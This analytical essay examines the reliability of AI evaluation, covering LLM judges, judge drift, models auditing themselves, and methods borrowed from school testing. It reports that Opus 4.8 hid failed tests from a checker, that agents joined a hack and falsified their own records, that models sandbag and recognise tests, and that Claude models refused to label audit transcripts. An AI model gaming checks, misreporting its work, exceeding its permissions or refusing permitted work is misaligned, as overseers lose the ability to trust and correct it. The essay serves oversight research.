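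The design holds quality constant by giving the same answers to different judges. Suppose student A learned from judge A, and student B from judge B. If judge A prefers student A in 60% of comparisons but judge B does so in only 45%, the 15-point difference cannot come from the quality of the answers. It could still come from a difference in the judges' preferences unrelated to the training data. Finding the same pattern across several pairs of judges and students makes that explanation less likely, since the judges would have to favor their own students by coincidence each time.

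Preference leakage could also affect search. Rank1's developers trained it on written reasoning from DeepSeek's model R1, according to Meng and colleagues. If R1 judged a search system containing Rank1, it might favour documents chosen by reasoning like its own. The system could search without calling R1, so looking for R1 among its components would not reveal the connection.

### Why more judges help so little

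An obvious remedy is a panel of judges from different companies. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right more often:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78%

If they all make the same errors, the majority is still right only 70% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was whichever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes from k, the number of judges, and r, the average correlation between their errors:

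effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

= 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1 ÷ 0.391). The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli estimates that a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of sentences, the panel did worse than its best member.

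All nine judges chose the same label for 319 of the 1,000 items, but 29 of those labels were wrong. A researcher who treated unanimous verdicts as correct would miss these errors.

The result partly depends on what counts as an error. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and the models may share a convention about what counts as a contradiction. But Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained little of the panel's shortfall. The problem also appeared when the same judges chose the better of two answers, a task on which they were together worth 2.0 votes. Kohli cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who studied more than 350 models and found that the models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

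Different kinds of judge can make the same errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper systems for applying a scoring guide. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Similar training, overly literal reading of the guide, or disagreement among the human raters might explain this, but the study could not establish which.

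Averaging also preserves any bias that all the judges share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' and people's ratings of how verbose some responses were. The models' ratings correlated at 0.87 with the actual length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Length is part of verbosity, but people evidently also considered whether the words were useful.

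A mixed panel can still reduce the effect of a single judge's favouritism. If one of nine judges gives its own model family an extra point and the others don't, the average rises by only 0.11. Panels also tend to do better than their average member, as Kohli acknowledges, which is useful if nobody knows which member is best. They do much less to reduce the effect of a preference that most judges share.

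Researchers can also use a small set of human judgments to estimate and correct a judge's errors. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the human data needed by more than half. A team that would need 1,000 human judgments without the judge would still need at least 500 with it. This is a serious problem for evaluating the most capable models, because there may be no better model to judge them.

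### Changing only the judge

Evaluators also replace their judge models when newer ones come out. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge. They measured how often each judge agreed with human labels on four datasets.

| Dataset | Smallest Qwen3 judge (1.7B) | Largest Qwen3 judge (32B) |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% |
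| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Chatbot Arena sample | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% |

The larger judge was much better on LLMBar, which contains pairs of answers designed to mislead judges, but no better on PandaLM. The two judges may still have given very different verdicts on PandaLM, where one misjudged 22% of pairs and the other 23%. If they misjudged entirely different pairs, they disagreed on 45% of all pairs.

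Yang and colleagues also tested four successive versions of another model, MiniMax, and found no significant improvement from one version to the next on any dataset. The latest version, M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when they reversed the order of the two answers. Asking the same judge repeatedly also helped little. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time on LLMBar with one vote and 48.2% with a majority of five.

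Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared the scores that older and newer judges from three model families gave the same machine learning research proposals. The score shifts below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary.

| Judge replacement | Shift in average score | Change in the top 30% of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% |
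| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% |

The Gemma shift was small enough to be chance, and some of the changes in the top 30% are noise, since these judges don't always give a proposal the same score twice. But the results show that newer judges aren't always stricter. If a company switched from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, its scores could rise by a third of a standard deviation without any change in its product.

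The new Mistral judge had a worse problem, giving 93% of the proposals the same score, so it could hardly rank them. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal and could list the flaws, so someone who read only the explanations might not have noticed. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores. The same judge could still tell good work from bad on code reviews, so a judge that works for one task may fail on another.

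Anchors help with this kind of drift, but they have to resemble the items being studied. The new Gemma judge was 0.30 SD stricter than the old one on 48 anchor proposals, many of which Zhang and Yang had chosen because they were clearly sound or clearly flawed, but only 0.11 SD stricter on the wider set. Using the anchors' shift to adjust the wider set's scores would have overcorrected them.

Adjusting the average would not have restored the old ranking either. If the old judge gave two proposals a 6 and the new one gives them a 5 and an 8, no rule for converting old scores into new ones can predict which proposal gets the 8. Zhang and Yang found that the best such rule removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

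Zhang and Yang recommend that before switching judges, evaluators have both the old and new judge grade a varied set of anchors, using about 200 gradings in all. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, evaluators should not use it. If it changes the order by more than ordinary noise, they should grade the old items again. If it shifts only the average, they can adjust for that. Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds for these decisions after seeing some of their data, but the rule also gave the matching diagnosis for two later pairs of judges.

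Regrading old items is easier with a judge model than with people, because researchers can save an open model and run the identical version years later. Keeping the old judge avoids drift in the grading standard, but that judge may be too weak to assess newer systems. A newer judge may be more capable, and regrading everything with it would put all the scores on one scale. But if it shares training data with the newer systems, regrading would not remove its bias toward them.

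## Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol: models used to examine themselves

People now rely on AI models to run safety tests and to read and summarise the results. Sometimes the model doing this work is also one of those being examined. Anthropic disclosed one such case in February 2026, and another arose that summer when outside researchers investigated a group of OpenAI's agents.

### Debugging its own tests

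AI companies usually publish a system card with each major model, describing the model and the tests they ran on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a short section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure". Anthropic discloses there that staff used the model extensively, through the coding agent Claude Code, to debug the software that ran the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems.

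Evaluation software gives a model its tasks, records what it does and scores the result. Anyone who edits the software can change a model's score without changing the model. Anthropic therefore identified the risk that a misaligned model (one with goals its developers do not want) could influence the tools meant to measure its capabilities.

Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It believed its standard training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it found no evidence of such goals in this one. But it warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It said it was monitoring the risk and developing ways to reduce it.

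### How much a clean result is worth

The argument is partly circular. Anthropic trusts the model's work on the tests partly because Anthropic found no dangerous goals in the model, but it looked for those goals with a process that the model had helped to maintain. The disclosure does not list which tests the model worked on, so it is hard to say how much of the search this affects.

Suppose that before testing there is a 2% chance that a model has dangerous goals. Sound tests would expose a dangerous model 90% of the time and never accuse a harmless one. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is

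(2% × 10%) ÷ (2% × 10% + 98%) = 0.2%

Now suppose that a dangerous model could use its access to the software to hide, so that the tests would expose it only 10% of the time:

(2% × 90%) ÷ (2% × 90% + 98%) = 1.8%

A clean result makes the danger ten times less likely if the tests are sound, but barely changes its likelihood if the model can influence them. In that case, nearly all the reassurance comes from Anthropic's initial estimate of 2%.

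That starting figure represents Anthropic's confidence in its training methods, which does not depend on the tests of Opus 4.6. But Anthropic has since become less confident about alignment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

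A detection rate of 10% is probably too pessimistic for Opus 4.6. To hide that well, the model would have had to distort many different tests in a consistent direction without any staff noticing. It also exceeded most of Anthropic's thresholds on short tests of AI research ability, which one would not expect from a model successfully hiding that ability.

However, both of Anthropic's reasons concern hidden goals, and a model can distort its own evaluation without having hidden goals. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks, but bugs in the scoring software mark five of its successes as failures and five of its failures as successes. The recorded score is still 60. Staff ask the model to look into its recorded failures, and it finds and corrects the five that should have been successes. If nobody checks the recorded successes, the score rises to 65.

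Human programmers can make the same mistake. In a test of a dangerous skill, the mistake would make the model look more dangerous than it is, so the company would be more cautious than it needed to be. In a test of misbehaviour, where staff are more likely to look for false alarms than for missed cases, it would make the model look safer.

A model may also interfere with a check just to finish its task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a case where a language model was supposed to stop Opus 4.8 from ending its work too early. Opus 4.8 concluded that the checker was wrong to reject its solution and took steps to hide signs of failed tests from the checker. Anthropic classed such behaviour as very rare. The behaviour doesn't require a coherent long-term goal, so it can't be ruled out just because there is no evidence of such a goal.

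### Evidence the model did not handle

When a model helps evaluate itself, the best check is evidence it had no chance to influence. Anthropic had some for Opus 4.6. The ARC Prize Foundation tested the model on private reasoning puzzles, and the companies Vals AI and Artificial Analysis tested it on professional tasks. If Anthropic's own capability scores were badly distorted, comparing them with these results might reveal it. But the outside tests measured capability, which doesn't show whether a model has dangerous goals.

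Behavioural tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs are more relevant, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, cites Apollo as saying that this awareness affected Apollo's ability to determine whether Opus 4.6 was aligned.

Anthropic also surveyed 16 of its staff, none of whom thought Opus 4.6 could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher. Because the model had roughly reached the thresholds on the automated tests, Anthropic relied mainly on this survey and on other impressions of the model's work. Bugs in the test software could not directly affect the survey. But the survey covered only the model's ability, and people can misjudge what a model adds to their work, as METR's first trial with programmers showed.

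Researchers can also test an evaluation process by giving it a model they know is bad. Anthropic did this with three models it had trained to carry out sabotage. Its automated auditing agent caught only one of them by itself. A person caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts that automated scoring had rated highest for concerning behaviour.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, can be hard to detect even with many tools. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which sandbagged under certain conditions. A second team studied the models' answers, examined their internal workings and trained them further, but could not reliably identify the ones that sandbagged. A clean result from such methods is therefore only moderate evidence that a model is not hiding its abilities, even if the model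 never worked on the software used to test it.

As a simpler check on the edits, staff could keep a copy of the test software from before the model changed it and run both versions on the same saved answers. If the scores matched, the edits had not affected the marking of those answers. If they differed, staff could focus on the edits that caused the difference.

### Later system cards

Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.8 in May, Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 in September have no section on evaluation integrity under time pressure. They do include a Claude model's review of the alignment assessment, the part of the card about misaligned behaviour.

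The card for Opus 4.7 had included a similar review by Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. All Things How reports that the review criticised the assessment as a product of time pressure, and that Anthropic broadly agreed. Staff were evidently still under the pressure that had led them to use Opus 4.6 on its own tests.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to many of its internal Slack channels and asked it whether a near-final draft fairly represented what staff had been discussing. Mythos Preview found the draft broadly accurate but recommended several changes. One was to acknowledge more clearly that Anthropic had not tested specifically for "training-gaming", in which a model behaves in whatever way training rewards without having the intended goals. Anthropic agreed that better measurements of this would be desirable.

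A review like this can catch a company leaving out something its staff know, but is much less likely to catch something that neither the staff nor their tests noticed. Mythos Preview's judgment also depended on its earlier work. When Anthropic did not tell it to avoid previous reviews, it found the one it had written for Opus 4.7 and produced a very similar one.

Models also gathered much of the evidence for the assessment. Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Opus 4.8, and researchers read summaries and related transcripts. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that versions of Opus 4.7 also acted as investigator and judge in other tests of Opus 4.8. Anthropic had checked for self-preference by testing whether judges gave higher scores to work labelled as Claude's. The critique correctly points out that a judge can ignore the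 label and still share the errors of the model it is judging.

This is a reason to be less confident in the assessment, but models were not its only source of evidence. Experts spent more than a hundred hours on the assessment and read at least hundreds of transcripts themselves. The UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs also ran tests, which the critique accepts as a partial answer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 and the card for Fable 5.1 each add a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is. These sections cover the models' internal workings and possible sandbagging on tests of dangerous capabilities. Both topics bear on whether a model could be hiding something, but the sections don't address who edits the test software.

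### Reading 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity test joined in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They published their findings on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

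The investigators' evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using free credits from its developer, OpenAI.

Sol was also one of the models under investigation. It accounted for roughly 5% of the agents in the attack and about 10% of the transcripts in the largest set (122 of 1,196). Nearly all the other agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model that the investigators could not use. OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained that model, so outsiders cannot tell how closely it is related to Sol.

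The investigators searched the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time for a particular kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. In each search, Sol went through every transcript in sections, listed the relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the others, looked at some of the surrounding transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators used these write-ups to decide what to read themselves.

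This process makes omissions hard to correct. An agent or a person may later notice a passage that Sol wrongly listed, but if Sol leaves out an important passage, the next agent and the investigators probably won't see it.

### What could have gone wrong

METR describes the analysis agents as "often-unreliable" and reports that they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to understand, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Short passages were difficult to check because they might make sense only after a lot of further reading. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

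The agents made mistakes that took a while to discover. One left out a large amount of data when preparing an early chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect they missed other errors.

One comparison gives a rough idea of how much the agents could overlook. During the second visit, the investigators searched an early, incomplete set of transcripts for the writers of 15 messages about the attack and found 3. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts in more detail and found 6. The sample is tiny, but the first search missed at least half of the writers who could be found in those transcripts.

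Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked by the investigators to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was, because other agents had approved the change. METR saw no sign that either reviewer was lying, but summaries like these could make the whole group of agents look better than it was.

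Finally, the method did not protect against a reviewer that lied. Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity that it knew was unwanted, and METR worried that reading about this might encourage Sol to side with those agents again. The investigators noticed no specific lies but were not confident that they would have noticed them.

These problems do not affect all the findings equally. When an agent reports that something happened and cites the passage, a person can look it up. For example, the investigators had an agent use the later, fuller set of transcripts to trace 100 random messages to their authors. It found the exact action that sent 93 of them, which a person could check in the transcript, and probably the right author for another six.

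The investigators could also compare some results with outside records. The transcripts did not give a time for each action, so the agents helped build a method for estimating it. OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within seconds or a few minutes. Errors could be much larger where a transcript had few clues about timing.

A report that something did not happen is harder to trust than a report that it did. An early search for deception missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. After follow-up work uncovered examples, a dedicated search identified at least 96 transcripts with falsified entries, but the investigators found that it had missed several others. They also report finding no case in which an agent successfully changed earlier parts of its transcript. That may well be true, but it depends much more than a positive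 finding would on Sol having read carefully and reported honestly.

### Was there another way?

METR argues in its defence that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. A rough calculation supports this. If the transcripts averaged 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each. Reading all 1,300 would take 130,000 hours, or 65 years of full-time work.

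This is a good argument for using AI, and the investigators' openness about its errors makes their report more useful. The argument is weaker as a reason to rely so heavily on one of the models under investigation. Another company's model could have reread some of the transcripts, and its disagreements with Sol would have shown people where to look. But OpenAI might not have let another company's model process such sensitive records, and that model could still have made some of the same errors.

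People could also check a random sample of short excerpts without first seeing Sol's assessments of them. The investigators did read some randomly chosen excerpts. With a large enough sample, they could estimate how often Sol misses common behaviour, but this would not work well for rare behaviour. If one excerpt in a thousand contained a serious deception, a sample of 200 would have an 82% chance of containing none.

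### Testing AI auditors on labelled transcripts

METR's warnings prompted Hall and Thompson (2026) to measure, in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, how well models detect misbehaviour that people have already identified. They used MALT, a collection of transcripts from METR in which AI agents work on software and research tasks. Human reviewers had labelled some of the transcripts for misbehaviour. They repeated METR's earlier tests of AI auditors with two older models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

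An auditor that flags anything slightly suspicious catches more misbehaviour but also raises more false alarms. Hall and Thompson therefore compared the auditors at a fixed false-alarm rate, where each wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent transcripts. The best auditors caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on tasks and about 80% of sandbagging cases.

Those are good results, but with a 5% false-alarm rate, most flagged transcripts will be false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. The auditor flags 80 of these and 495 (5%) of the other 9,900. Only 80 of the 575 flagged transcripts (14%) are real cases, and the auditor misses 20 real cases.

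The auditor can still help to estimate how common sandbagging is, if its error rates are known:

estimated share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

= (5.75% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 1%

This fits Hall and Thompson's conclusion that AI auditors are very useful for measuring how often agents misbehave, but not yet good enough when it is important to catch nearly every case. Even measuring how often agents misbehave requires accurate error rates for the auditor. If the false-alarm rate on the new transcripts were 6% instead of 5%, the auditor would flag 674 of them, and the formula would give 2.3%, more than twice the true figure.

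### Can a model audit its own family?

Hall and Thompson leave this question mostly for later work, and their main results cannot answer it. A detection rate of 80% is an average that could hide a large difference between families. If three quarters of the cases came from other companies' models and the auditor caught 90% of those, it would need to catch only 50% of its own family's cases to reach the same average:

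(75% × 90%) + (25% × 50%) = 80%

An investigator who applied the 80% figure to transcripts that all came from the auditor's own model family would then greatly underestimate how much the auditor had missed.

A better test would have auditors from two companies read labelled transcripts from both. Suppose they caught these shares of the cases:

| | Company A's models | Company B's models |
|---|---|---|
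| Auditor from A | 70% | 90% |
| Auditor from B | 85% | 75% |

Each auditor does 15 points worse than the other on transcripts from its own company's models. A difference in general ability could not explain this, because each auditor beats the other on one set of transcripts. The researchers would still need to find out whether the auditors were protecting related models or shared their blind spots.

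Any such test scores auditors against human reviewers' labels, so it provides little evidence about misbehaviour that people also overlook. The sandbagging cases are also somewhat artificial, because researchers typically produced them by telling a model to sabotage a task and then removing mentions of this instruction from its written reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different or fewer clues.

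Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 could not be used as auditors because they refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable.

An auditor that performs well on labelled transcripts could also behave differently in a real investigation, where its report might have consequences for related models. Investigators could test for this by mixing labelled transcripts in with the real ones and checking whether the auditor reports the known cases, but this works only if the auditor cannot tell them apart. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Opus 4.8, when asked, distinguished evaluations from real use with 79% accuracy.

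## Designs for keeping an evaluation independent

School testing programmes have dealt for decades with changing questions and markers whose standards shift. The Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS) tests pupils in the fourth and eighth grades every four years and reports whether each country's results are rising or falling. Computers mark about 80% of its questions, and people mark the rest, such as written explanations. The markers in 2023 may be stricter than those in 2019.

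### Marking old answers again

Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues (2024), in *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS*, describe how the programme checks for this. For each reused question that people mark, the organisers give every country 200 of its pupils' answers from the previous round. Everyone who marks the reused questions has to take part, grading these old answers as part of their normal work and using the same scoring guide as before. The organisers then compare the new marks with the old ones. This method is close to the shuffled pile of essays that Campbell and Stanley recommended.

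The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) also has its current markers re-mark answers from earlier years. For questions with two or three possible marks, NAEP expects agreement between the old and new marks to be within 8% of the agreement between two markers in the earlier year. If a team falls outside the limits, its trainer and subject specialists look for the cause, such as poor training or particular markers who need help, according to NAEP's *Scoring Monitoring*.

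A minimum agreement rate can miss a change in leniency. Suppose two markers agreed on 95% of answers in the first year, and when they disagreed, the second was stricter as often as more lenient. Later markers agree with the old marks on 88% of answers, which is still above the minimum. If all the extra disagreements favour the pupils, the share of answers marked correct has risen by 7 percentage points. Evaluators therefore need to check the direction of disagreements as well as their number.

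The choice of old answers matters too. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, and that markers in both years misjudge 10% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The first markers accept 740 answers and reject 260. The organisers pick 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers for a second marking.

| First mark | Answers picked | Accepted the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 100 | 88 |
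| Rejected | 100 | 35 |
| Total | 200 | 123 |

The number of accepted answers rises from 100 to 123, although the markers haven't changed. The sample contains too many rejected answers, and many of those rejections were mistakes that the second marking corrected.

Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, instead compare the new marks with second marks from the original year. If a second marker in 2019 also accepted 35% of the answers that the first had rejected, 35% in 2023 does not indicate drift. In their simulations, this comparison detected drift well and the usual one did not. They say the same issues arise when one automated scoring engine replaces another. An evaluator who tests a new judge model on equal numbers of good and bad answers could therefore detect a shift that hasn't occurred.

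Scoring drift in school tests can be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay markers became slightly stricter on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect was less than one point on scales of 432 to 582 points. Measurement Inc. is a scoring company, so it has an interest in this result. The result is also weak evidence about AI assessment, because people who judge AI systems may also use them to write, while essay markers do not write with the help of the pupils they mark.

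### Linking one test to the next

TIMSS also has to replace its questions without losing the comparison with earlier years. *TIMSS 2023 Achievement Scaling Implementation* (Fishbein, Yin and Bezirhan, 2024) reports that eight of the 14 blocks of questions in each subject and grade came from 2019, and that seven of those were used to link the new results to the earlier ones. In fourth-grade mathematics, this gave 84 shared questions and 99 that were new or treated as new.

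The organisers fit one statistical model to the answers from both years, and assume that each shared question is equally hard in both. Suppose the model puts the average pupil at 0.10 in 2019 and 0.15 in 2023, in units of one standard deviation. If the published results for 2019 had an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the average for 2023 is

500 + 100 × (0.15 − 0.10) = 505

A chain of such links connects the 2023 results to the original scale of 1995.

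A shared question can become easier, for example because it has leaked. The organisers of TIMSS compare each shared question's results between rounds and look for changes that appear in many countries (Tyack, Fishbein and colleagues, 2025, *Reviewing the TIMSS Achievement Data*). When a question behaves differently between years, NAEP sometimes treats it as a separate question in each year, so that it no longer links them. These checks work only if most shared questions stay the same. If all of them leaked equally, the rise in scores would look like progress.

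Even small changes to a test can affect its results. NAEP's reading scores seemed to fall steeply between 1984 and 1986, and Zwick (1992) attributes part of the fall to changes in the test, including in the order of the questions. According to Education Week (1990), officials agreed not to report the 1986 results, and the report on the problem concluded that a measure should not be changed when it is being used to measure change.

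Makers of AI benchmarks can use both methods. They can also run a saved model, unchanged, on each new edition, whereas schools cannot give the 2023 test to the pupils of 2019 as they were then. If an old model scores 60% on one edition and 45% on the next, the new edition is harder for that model. Makers would need to test several old models, because an edition built from the mistakes of a few models is harder for those models than for others.

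Test questions are harder to keep secret from AI models than from pupils. Each TIMSS round tests new pupils, most of whom have not seen the questions reused from earlier rounds. When an evaluator sends a private question to a model on a company's servers, the company receives a copy, and the question could end up in the training data for the next model. Reused questions may therefore become unreliable sooner in AI tests.

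### Saving, replacing and mixing judge models

Saving one version of a judge model prevents drift, but evaluators need either the model's weights or a company that will keep the old version running. The judge also becomes outdated, and developers have years to learn its mistakes. Saving a version doesn't stop systems from using the judge to choose their output, as some search systems did.

Zhang and Yang recommend rescoring a fixed set of items when the judge changes. This takes little work unless the new judge changes the ranking, in which case evaluators have to grade all the old work again. Rescoring also misses any bias that affects only new work. For example, a new judge could grade every old item exactly as the old judge did and still score a new system from its own model family too highly.

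To look for this bias, evaluators could also have the old judge grade some of the new work. If the judges agree on the old answers but the new judge scores the new system's answers a point higher than the old judge does, the new judge may be biased, or it may have detected improvements that the old judge did not. People would have to grade a sample of those answers to find out which.

Mixing judges from different companies reduces the effect of any one judge's favouritism. The cost grows with the number of judges, and so does the number of replacements. A panel of nine judges that each last a year needs nine replacements a year, but each one affects the panel's scores less. If a new judge is 0.45 standard deviations more lenient than the one it replaces, the panel's average rises by only 0.05. Evaluators could also replace one judge at a time and use the other eight to link scores from before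 and after the change, much as TIMSS uses its shared questions. A mixed panel still does not remove errors that most of its judges share, which were a large part of the errors made by Kohli's nine judges.

### Private tests chosen at random

If developers know what a test covers, they can concentrate on that and neglect everything else. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer chooses a model, and the evaluator then runs the test and publishes the score. The developer wants a high score. The evaluator wants the model to perform well on all tasks, weighted by how much each matters to society, but it knows only some of those tasks.

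Suppose tasks A, B and C matter equally and the evaluator can test only A and B. The developer divides its effort among the three tasks, and the score on each task is the square root of the share of effort that task receives.

| What the developer expects | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A published test of A and B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.47 |
| One task at random from A, B and C | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

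Keeping the test private raises the average from 0.47 to 0.58. This works because the developer thinks the evaluator knows more than it does, and so wrongly believes that C might be on the test.

Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published test can guarantee the best result if it leaves out some tasks. For any such test, they can construct a missing task on which the developer's choice does badly enough to matter. This is a worst-case result. If training a model for mathematics also improves its programming, leaving programming out of the test may do little harm.

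They also prove a limit on what society loses when the evaluator draws a single task at random:

loss ≤ 4 × B × distance

B is the largest difference between any two models' scores on a single task. The distance is half the sum of the differences between how likely the developer thinks each task is and how much it matters. In the second row of the table the two match, so the distance and the loss are both zero. If the developer instead guesses that only A and B can come up, the distance is

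½ × (1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3) = 1/3

and the limit is 1.33 × B. But the loss can never exceed B anyway, because B is already the largest possible difference between two models. The guarantee is therefore empty unless the distance is below a quarter, which requires a developer with a fairly accurate idea of what matters to society and a belief that the evaluator might test all of it.

Repeating the test reveals the secret. If the developer has seen m of the N tasks in earlier rounds, the limit becomes 4 × B × m ÷ (m + N), even for a developer who knew every task and started with perfect beliefs. With 400 tasks and 20 rounds, drawing one task per round keeps the limit at 0.19 × B. Drawing ten per round reduces the random error in each score by about two thirds, but it raises the limit to 1.33 × B, which again guarantees nothing.

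Truong and colleagues propose continually adding tasks where incident reports or audits reveal gaps. They simulated 200 rounds with 400 tasks from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The evaluator at first knew only tasks that needed four of the eight skills. The loss rose and then fell with new tasks, but kept growing without them. The simulated developer behaves as the proofs assume, so the simulation does not show how real companies would respond. Progress may also be slow in practice. HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

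The game also assumes that every task's score is correct and that a higher score is a real improvement. A private test therefore doesn't correct for readers whose taste has changed, or for a judge that makes the same mistakes as the system. Keeping a test private also makes its scores harder for outsiders to check, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge.

### Benchmarks that expire

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, summer 2026) argues that oversight bodies should keep checking their own instruments. It gives the example of the Hubble Space Telescope, whose main mirror was about two microns off its correct shape. The mirror had passed its tests because the testing instruments were badly calibrated and nobody had made an effective independent check.

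The argument for these proposals rests partly on the overstated claim that AI models adapt to an evaluation while it is going on, without anyone having to act. A model's weights normally stay fixed during a test, and its developer uses the results when training the next version. But the proposals make sense whether or not models adapt during a test.

One design is to report several measures instead of a single score. If a model's helpfulness rises from 70 to 90 while its safety falls from 90 to 75, the average rises from 80 to 82.5 and hides the loss of safety. Separate scores would reveal that loss, unless both came from a judge model that had become more lenient. A longer list of scores also gives a company more to choose from when it advertises its product.

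Another design is to give every major evaluation framework an expiry date, after which it is invalid unless someone shows that it still measures what it should. Gasser and colleagues list warning signs for reviewers, such as a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best systems, and benchmark gains without matching gains in real use.

The companies being overseen could gain influence over the body that carries out these reviews. Suppose a safety test is due for renewal and the two largest developers are failing it. They have the money and the experts to argue that the test is out of date, and they may hold most of the data on how their models behave in use. Gasser and colleagues recommend several evaluators with different incentives, which would help, but someone would still have to decide whose findings to accept.

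A fixed rule, such as retiring a test once the best five systems all score above 95%, would leave less room for lobbying than discretion would. But Gasser and colleagues also worry about oversight that becomes predictable, and a developer could get rid of an inconvenient test by training hard for it. The proposal doesn't say how to balance the risk of lobbying against the risk of gaming.

Revision also breaks comparisons over time. When NAEP moved its writing test to computers in 2011, it could no longer compare the results with earlier ones. Running the old and new tests together for one round would provide a link, at the cost of a second test. Each link adds some error. If one link has a typical error of 2 points and the errors are independent, a chain of four has an error of

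2 × √4 = 4 points

A benchmark retired because its answers have leaked is also a poor basis for comparing scores with those on its successor. Makers should therefore start replacing questions before the old ones leak, and keep some from each edition in the next, as TIMSS does. With an expiry date, they can plan when the overlap has to begin.

### Evaluators from outside the company

Outside checks of AI systems are still uncommon. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than 5% about half the time. 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them, which also makes it hard to rerun an old test as a fixed point of comparison.

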